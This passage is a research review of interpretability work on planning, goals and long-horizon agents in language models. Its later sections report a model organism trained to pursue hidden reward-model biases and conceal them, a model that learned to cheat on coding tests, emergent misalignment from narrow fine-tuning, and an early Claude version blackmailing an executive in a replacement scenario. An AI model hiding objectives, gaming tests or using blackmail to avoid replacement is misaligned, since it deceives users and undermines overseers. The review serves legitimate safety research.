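The best-known evidence for planning over a longer stretch comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph showed features for the sound of "it" activating features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model wrote any of the second line. The rabbit features also helped produce the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

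The intervention meets both conditions because it changed the ending and the words that led to it. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when done at the newline. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" there made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The added word often didn't rhyme, so this result shows that the model can write towards a word that someone places at the newline, but not that it normally places one there itself. Features for a planned word appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder failed to capture them in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

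Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one turning an activation into a description and the other rebuilding the activation from it. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered with the difference:

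Δ = rebuilt(edited description) − rebuilt(original description)

new h = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

Here |h| is the length of the activation and α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be partly lost in the rebuilding.

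This is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku result. The example of a successful edit, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", keeps the first five words of the original line. The edit clearly changed the line's final word, but there is less evidence that it changed how the model led up to that word.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model at the end of a couplet's first line, using the average difference in its activations between lines with two different rhymes. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering worked in every model, and they conclude that planning is universal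 in models with at least 1 billion weights.

That conclusion depends on where they steered. In most of the models, steering had a pronounced effect only at the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's representation is much like changing the prompt, so a model that improvises would also produce a different rhyme. The newline is a better place to look for a plan because the newline itself doesn't specify a rhyme.

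In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions by activation patching, using pairs of couplets whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
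| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the upcoming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. In the others, the rhyme information at later tokens evidently comes from the rhyme word itself. This might also help explain why Neel Nanda's team could not reproduce the J-lens poetry results on Qwen 3.6 27B, although that model is newer than those in the table.

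In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the newline at about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost entirely from the newline to the rhyme word. Passing the other rhyme through these five heads alone switched 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole vector at the best single layer. These figures come from five pairs of prompts. They also measure changes in the rhyme's sound, so the heads could be carrying a constraint ("end in -ight") rather than a chosen word like "night".

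### Does the line lead up to its ending?

If a model plans a rhyme, the words before it should make that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result with Qwen3. Steering made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose its last word, which may have hidden any help from the preceding words. In Maar and colleagues' test, those words were the only clue to the rhyme.

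The two studies agree more about timing, with both finding that the rhyme mostly affects word choice near the end of the second line. Qwen3-14B writes most of that line with little sign of a plan. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then direct the model's attention back to the first line, where it picks up the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only towards its end. Copying these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These models may therefore plan a closing phrase, such as "in the night", rather than a whole line.

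Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to improve. During text prediction, failing to plan for a later word also has few consequences, because the training text supplies the correct "an" before it even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs might encourage more planning.

### Apparent planning that was improvisation

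A steering result can look like planning when the intervention only forces the model's next word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported replicating the Haiku finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Haiku, injecting a rhyme feature worked at a single position. But this position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and a July 2026 correction withdrew the claim to have found the same planning site.

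The follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When a model still had a whole line to write, injecting a word at the newline made the line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the newline's entire vector at every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation, because the models tested are much smaller than Haiku.

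Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found improvisation in a small model. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features promoting "habit" mattered only immediately before that word. Of 60 short programming tasks the model could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It also had planning features, sometimes for a wrong answer, so they think instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

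Their test may be too easy to pass, however. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token. In one task, suppressing a feature for the "1" in `x[1]` made the model write a closing bracket instead of a comma. This ended the expression, so the "1" had nowhere to appear, regardless of what the feature normally does. In another task, the earliest supposed plan for a "2" in the formula for tetrahedral numbers was at the word "find" in the instructions, before the model had read what it was supposed to find.

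### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

The mechanisms are clearer in networks trained to play games, where the rules determine which future moves matter. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built around a transformer. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as having 15 layers, about 109 million parameters and one token position for each of the 64 squares. The network normally works with a separate search program, but Jenner and colleagues studied it alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Each of their puzzles has one clearly winning line of three moves, made up of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

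*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises three kinds of evidence that a chess network looks ahead. First, a probe could read the third move from the network's activations. Second, when activations were replaced one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move. Third, certain attention heads carry information from that square back to the square where the first move lands, and cutting this connection made the right first move much less likely. The network therefore uses a future move to choose its current one. These results locate part of the look-ahead but don't explain how the network finds the winning line.

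Finding a plan inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do, because it may not follow that plan. Sandmann and colleagues converted each layer's activations into move probabilities and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the solution ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The three kinds of evidence for look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Steering against the late layers' bias toward safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

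Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects them. This plan improves over the first few steps of a level, and the network sometimes moves the player in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute.

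In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the algorithm in a network of this kind. Its memory contains several maps of the board, which they call path channels, each associated with one direction. High activity at a square means that a box arriving there will go in that direction. Learned weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Negative values can also travel back along a path, erasing its last few steps so that another path can replace them. No account of planning in a language model is as detailed. One reason is that this network lays out its plan on a map of the board, and nobody has found a comparable map for the plot of a story or the structure of an argument.

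### Beyond a line of text

The evidence for planning over longer stretches of text comes mostly from decoding upcoming text from a model's activations, and it weakens quickly with distance. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline while models write out their reasoning, with longer foresight only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern.

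Tokens may be the wrong unit for studying planning, since a writer can know what happens next in a story without knowing the words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories. They labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes could predict the type of event at least four events ahead, but predictors that saw only the text so far did about as well, except for the next event. For later events, the probes may have picked up what any reader could guess from the story rather than a plan. Steering one model, OLMo, with a direction for social events raised or lowered their share in its stories. In a small pilot, steering Gemma had no such effect, even though its coming events were the easiest to decode.

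Fuller planning also involves considering options and rejecting some. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tried to decode the path a model did not take in simple symbolic worlds. The main probe got both versions of a world right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. In a later experiment that stopped the probe from finding the answer by elimination, it scored 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Sion stresses that a failed probe doesn't show that the model represents no alternatives.

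As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a plan with many dependent subgoals inside a language model. To repair a program, for example, a model has to reproduce the fault before it can find the cause, and find the cause before it can choose a fix. To show that the model plans the repair, as defined above, researchers would need to find a representation of the fix or another later subgoal while the model is still working on an earlier one. Changing that representation should then change the earlier steps that prepare for that subgoal and leave unrelated steps unchanged.

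## Does a model store its goals anywhere that can be found?

A plan is always for something, so a model that plans must in some way register what it is aiming at. Researchers use the word "goal" for at least three different things. Suppose a model books flights for an airline's customers:

- A prompted target is what the current text asks for. A customer wants the cheapest flight to Rome, and the model looks for it.
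- A trained disposition is a tendency that training has left in the weights. The model offers insurance with every booking, whatever the customer wants.
- A persistent aim carries over from one context to another and guides the choice of means. The model tries to raise the airline's profits. It offers insurance, but if the customer already has some, it recommends a dearer flight instead. When someone asks it for a report on rival airlines, it leaves out the cheapest.

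Arguments about losing control of AI concern persistent aims, because a prompted target ends with the task and people can learn to expect a fixed habit. But a habit and an aim can produce the same behaviour for a long time, and the difference may show only when the usual means stop working. If offering insurance stops working, a model with only the habit keeps offering it, while a model with the aim tries something else.

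### A target that researchers could move

Researchers have found and redirected something like a goal in a small network trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights, trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in later tests, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

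About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high values mark where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 channels with those from another maze, then checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Manually raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often made the network go to the matching spot in the maze and ignore the real cheese.

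This control was only partial. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave each step on the direct route to a chosen square an average probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square gave a higher probability than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The 11 channels record where the cheese is, which is only part of a goal. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the presence of cheese changes the activations. Subtracting this change made the network less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there, but adding it did not make the network more likely to go. How the network uses the location depends on later layers and on the maze. Three distances, including the one from the dividing point to the cheese, correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with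 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the network responds to both.

### Reading the target in a grid world

A language model usually gets its goal from the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 × 15 cells. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers recorded its activations just before it began to reason and just before it gave its move. They then trained classifiers on these activations to identify what each cell contained, such as a wall, the agent or the goal.

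A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of cells correctly before the model began reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, while a linear probe reached only 39.1%, so most of this information can't be read out linearly. The decoded map was blurred, but the most likely positions it gave for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

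After the model reasoned, decoding accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the model's next move, where guessing gives 25%. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning were more informative, though the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from its surroundings towards the immediate choice.

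The decoded maps also helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the target with a faulty map. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since there are only four moves and often more than one is right. The share was highest, at 88.4%, on the most open grids that had any walls, where such coincidences are most likely.

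Decoding the goal square's position from a model's activations does not identify what makes the model move toward it. The goal square is in the prompt, and a model that had to count the walls or avoid the goal might represent the goal's position just as well. To identify what drives the movement, researchers would have to keep the grid the same, change the task, and look for components whose effect on the next move changes with the task. Arghal and colleagues' preliminary interventions show that this is still far off. They patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choice only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching single layers at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect.

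A habit learned in training may also interfere with the target given in the prompt. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

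### Representing the better action and choosing the worse

A model may represent which action would best serve its target and still not choose it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) tested this in two environments. One was a 5 × 5 grid where the model saw only the neighbouring cells and had to remember the rest. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searched for a product that fit a description.

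To measure how good an action is, they used the following values:

value in the grid = −(remaining steps to the goal after the move)

value in WebShop = average final reward over 40 continuations after the click

The number of steps is the length of the shortest path on the map the model has seen so far, treating unseen cells as open. In WebShop, the model produces the continuations. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to rank the available actions by these values, then compared the probe's top choice with the action the model took. In the grid, the model chose a worse action while the probe ranked the best one first in 34% to 58% of cases, and the reverse happened in at most 1.8% of cases. The reverse was more common in WebShop, at 8.3% to 12.7%, partly because the probe was right only about 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation.

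| Model | Probe right, choice wrong: grid | Probe right, choice wrong: WebShop | Grid success, before and after steering | WebShop reward, before and after steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The last two columns show what happened when the researchers tried to make the models act on the values. Steering along the probe's own direction had small and inconsistent effects. They got better results by comparing cases where the actions' values differ, such as a grid with a certain cell blocked and the same grid with it free. From these they fitted a matrix B that predicts how the activations change with the values:

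change in h ≈ B · (change in values)

During a task, the probe picked the better action, and B supplied the change to add to the activations. This worked best in late layers. Random changes of the same size and changes from a B fitted to shuffled data did not have the same consistent effect.

"Represented" may be too strong a word for what the probe finds. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it could have learned to combine facts that the model holds separately and never combines. In the grid, for example, the activations contain a very accurate map of the cells seen so far. The probe beat a simple distance rule when a wall required a detour, but this shows only that the activations contain enough information to rank the moves, not that the model has ranked them.

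Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, approached the problem from the model's side. In this follow-up to the February study, they inferred what GPT-OSS-20B values from the moves it makes, and used probes to estimate where it takes itself to be. They then calculated how much worse its move was than the best available one by those standards:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

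The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded position became less certain. Reasoning seems to bring the choice into line with the model's values without making its representation of the grid more precise. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate. Three failures the researchers examined show the same problem more simply, because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved into it.

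When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from another decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning. The edits they tried on its activations gave them limited control over the move. For a model that reasons in writing, some of what directs its next action may be in the text it has already produced.

### An objective that researchers planted

The target in these experiments is always in the prompt. Marks and colleagues built a model organism in 2025 to study an objective that the prompt does not mention. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the training. The model first learned 52 false claims about reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. It learned to satisfy the supposed preferences,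 for instance by adding chocolate to a recipe, without telling the user why.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to this model at the start of its replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral prompts (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on a bias (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings for all three kinds, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, or in the trained model when they used the older logit lens.

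One would expect a persistent aim to produce a reading that persists from arithmetic to baking. But the same reading would be expected if the model had learned that it is the kind of AI that people discuss in connection with reward models. The same model's readings also included "assistant" and "bot" whatever the user asked. Removing the two directions and checking whether the chocolate disappears would help to show whether the model uses them to choose its answers.

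Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason for caution, because it found that words linked to a behaviour can appear in J-lens readings when a model has only been trained on documents about it. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tests, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally had safety training. Gurnee and colleagues made its replies to 40 ordinary coding requests begin with "I" and looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the readings. These words were already common after the document training, before the model learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training made them less common. They never appeared on prompts unrelated to coding.

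### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Planting an objective takes deliberate effort, but broad changes in behaviour can also follow from narrow training. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They measured how much more active each of its 2.1 million features became after fine-tuning on bad advice:

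shift of a feature = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had shifted most, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

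Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining data, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad car-repair advice, for example, then strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. The same character would also give bad advice about money or medicine, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond car repair.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and the topic. Without this fine-tuning, steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature for a "harmful" jailbroken assistant made 62% of its answers misaligned. About a fifth of the roughly 30 features they chose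 for each model produced misalignment, but features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never did.

These features can steer the model, but how they work is only partly understood. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it could steer the model, and some features that were good at producing misalignment were poor at removing it. The origin of the characters is also uncertain. The web documents that activated the features most were often about villains and domination, yet fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the features interact to produce behaviour may require studying circuits.

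A persona may not amount to a goal. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt. One made the model declare that everyone should worship it, another made it lecture about how men and women should behave, and the third made it produce slogans for a mass movement. The tests score single replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They do not measure whether the model chooses its actions over many steps to gain power, and a model can talk like a tyrant in one reply without doing that.

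### Desperation and blackmail

Emotion vectors have influenced more complicated behaviour. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of activations for each emotion. They then tested these vectors in the blackmail scenario on an early version of the model, which blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The released version rarely does so. The "desperate" vector became most active as the model considered how little time remained and decided on blackmail. Steering with it raised the rate of blackmail, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

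The emotion vectors are poor candidates for a stored aim, even though they can change the means a model chooses. Moderate steering with "anger" made blackmail more common, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. If the model was blackmailing the executive to avoid replacement, the stronger steering defeated that aim instead of intensifying it. The vectors also mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is writing. When it tells a story, they follow the character's feelings, and afterwards they may return to the assistant's.

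### One structure or many dispositions?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have located a persistent goal in a language model. Shkolnikov wrote in September that, as far as was known, no experiment had shown that a deceptive goal was a model's own. The goal could always have come from the prompt, which would be enough to explain the behaviour. For safety, where a goal came from probably matters less than whether it persists when the prompt changes.

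One explanation for the lack of results is that goals are discrete structures and current tools are too crude to find them in large models. Shkolnikov's definition of agency fits this view, since it requires an objective that belongs to the system and causes its behaviour. Shkolnikov compares this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason for which someone acted. The maze network and the persona features offer some support for the view that goals are discrete, because changing one number or one direction redirected much of the behaviour in both cases. With the persona features, the change affected answers to unrelated questions.

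The alternative is that "goal" is only a summary of many dispositions, each active in some contexts. A system could then have a goal without any single structure that stores it. Arghal and colleagues describe a measure of goal-directedness that fits this view, proposed by MacDermott and colleagues in 2024 and building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It is based on how well an assumed set of preferences predicts a system's behaviour. The same maze network supports this view too, because distances in the maze predict which target it pursues. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals. The useless key, the variety of bad characters and the short-lived emotion vectors also fit better with many dispositions than with one aim.

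Researchers could compare the two explanations in the model trained on false claims about reward models, because its 52 biases have a common theme. They could add a convincing report to its prompt that reward models have begun to penalise chocolate. A model that aims for high scores from reward models should then leave chocolate out of its recipes, while a model with 52 separate habits should keep adding it. If the model leaves it out, researchers could look for a representation of what reward models score highly. If a single goal drives the biases, one edit to that representation should change the recipes, the code and the other biased outputs together, including in contexts that weren't used to find it. The model should also find new ways to raise its score when the usual ones are blocked. If each behaviour needs its own edit, and an edit found in one context fails in others, the evidence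 would favour separate dispositions.

The answer affects what a search for hidden goals can achieve. If goals are discrete, developers could in principle find an unwanted one, remove it and check that the related behaviours have gone. If goals are bundles of dispositions, removing one disposition would leave the others. Failing to find a central goal would also give little reassurance, because the dispositions together could still push behaviour in a consistent and harmful direction.

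## What is known about the internal workings of agents on long tasks?

A persistent aim matters most when a model has time to act on it, and models can now work through long tasks without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

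An agent is a model that works in a loop. It reads the state of its environment, writes some reasoning and an action, receives the result and starts again. Each token it writes takes one pass through the network, so a long task takes many thousands of passes. Most circuit studies explain a single pass, and the best evidence of planning in a language model covers one line of verse.

The figure of 27 hours is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the human completion times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. A tenfold increase also does not always mean the same amount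 of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even with both corrections, the tasks are far beyond the scale that circuit studies cover.

### A web agent that invents page elements

The web agent that chooses nonexistent buttons shows how much current tools can do with a realistic agent. Aghzal and colleagues gave it 300 tasks of at most ten steps each, and 32.6% of its actions were not on the list it had to choose from. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action.

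The researchers converted the activations at the start of these invented elements into word probabilities. The late layers converged on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore", and in layer 24 the Chinese word for "search" often came before the English one. The model seems to have picked a general strategy and then named the element that strategy would need, regardless of what was on the page.

At each step, the agent writes a one-sentence thought, then the type of action (such as a click), then a selector, a string that identifies one element on the page. The probe that predicts errors (AUROC 0.80) reads the prompt before the agent writes any of this, but steering works best later, as the agent begins the selector. The table shows the best result at each of the three points where the researchers tried steering.

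| Where the steering acts | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of the prompt, before the thought | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector field | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector string | 46.3% | 10.1% |

At the end of the prompt, then, the activations predict errors that steering there mostly fails to prevent. One possible reason is that the agent still has to write its thought and action type, and either could bring the mistake back. Once it has written them, a probe does well even at layer 0, where the network has hardly begun processing the text, so the words it has just written probably give much of the error away. (The rates are consistent with a test on only about 41 errors, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact figures.)

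Changing individual components did much less. Aghzal and colleagues amplified the output of one MLP at a time by a factor of ten, and added noise to one attention head at a time. This could make the agent produce an invalid selector, but not one that resembled its natural errors. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 gave a meaningless string of letters and zeros, whereas the natural errors were plausible phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Their best combined intervention tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24, which corrected 8.9% of errors and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. Steering can do far better because it changes the total in the residual stream, so researchers don't need to know which components contributed to it.

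The researchers made slightly more progress in finding which part of the prompt was responsible. When the agent had invented a "Search" element, adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. Restoring the residual stream then recovered 0.36, while restoring any single attention or MLP output recovered less than 0.08. But the largest recovery came from the last layer, at the point where the model writes the answer. Restoring the whole vector there nearly restores the answer itself, so it reveals little about how the list led to the choice.

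The agent doesn't always rely on the list, either. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same selector earlier in the task, so it could still copy the selector from the record of its past actions when the researchers corrupted the list.

A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text was no more informative, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that such an autoencoder may lack features for concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment, such as tracking a goal.

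### Runs that cannot be matched

Activation patching works best on two runs that differ in one respect, such as two prompts that name different landmarks. The web agent's valid and invented actions come from different websites, tasks and histories, so copying a vector from one run to another would change all of these at once.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matching pairs by taking a step where the agent had chosen a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the agent again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. The original and altered runs also diverged quickly. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs 28% of the time, and the word overlap between the two pages was 0.52, where 1 means the same vocabulary. Any later comparison would mix the effect of deleting the action with the effects of being on another page.

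*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) avoids the need for exact pairs by sampling many ways an agent's run might continue from each step and averaging over them to score that step. It then follows the agent's internal representations from step to step. This can show when a run starts to go wrong, but it doesn't supply the matched activations that patching needs to show which components made it go wrong.

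Even within a single step, the steering direction depended on the prompt's format. The original prompt listed the available actions in JSON, a structured data format, and the agent answered in JSON too. When the researchers switched to a numbered list, the same steering vector corrected 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, and still made 7.0% of valid actions invalid. They conclude that the direction encodes the format as well as the error. Training a probe on only one format gives it no examples that would separate the two.

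The order of the fields may be a second cause. The selector comes before the element's visible text in the JSON format but after it in the numbered list, so the agent may already have named a search box that isn't there by the time the steering acts. That would weaken the steering even if the direction represented the error perfectly. It wouldn't explain why the probes also became less accurate in the new format, so Aghzal and colleagues are probably at least partly right.

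### How agents use their layers

A different approach compares whole layers at successive turns of a task, without asking what any component does. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied three families of open models on runs of up to five turns, in which an agent did research, wrote code or worked with tables. They skipped one layer, *s*, and measured how much this changed what a later layer, *l*, adds to the residual stream:

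effect of *s* on *l* = largest value over all positions of |C(*l*) − C′(*l*)| / |C(*l*)|

One layer depends strongly on another if removing the second greatly changes what the first adds. In a coding task run through Qwen3-30B-Thinking, few layers depended strongly on one another in the first turn. By the fourth turn, strong dependencies extended across most of the network, and layers 10 to 45, which had mattered little for later tokens, had become important. The same pattern appeared in separate sets of tasks and in a second model, Minimax-M2.

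Cui and Luo also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the vector already in the stream. A negative value means that the layer partly cancels that vector. By the fifth turn, the layers alternated more often between reinforcing and cancelling, which Cui and Luo interpret as the model repeatedly correcting its representation of the task.

The study attributes the change to the growing complexity of the agent's task, but the input also gets longer with every turn. The measure takes the largest value over all positions, and a longer text is more likely to contain a large value even if the network processes every position as before. A control using long documents without a task would help separate the effects of length and complexity, but the study reports none. Minimax generated the runs, so Qwen's layers were processing a record of another agent's decisions.

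The study's other main measurement is where in the network an answer takes shape. In the Qwen models, layers stop reversing the direction of the residual stream about 40% of the way through the network, and the output settles at about 92%. In GLM-4.5-Air, the reversals stop at 28% for research tasks and 74% for code and tables. The study reports these figures for each type of task, not for each turn, so they don't show how the model's processing changes during a run. None of the measurements identifies what the layers are computing, such as the current subgoal or the result of the last action.

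### Computation that continues in text

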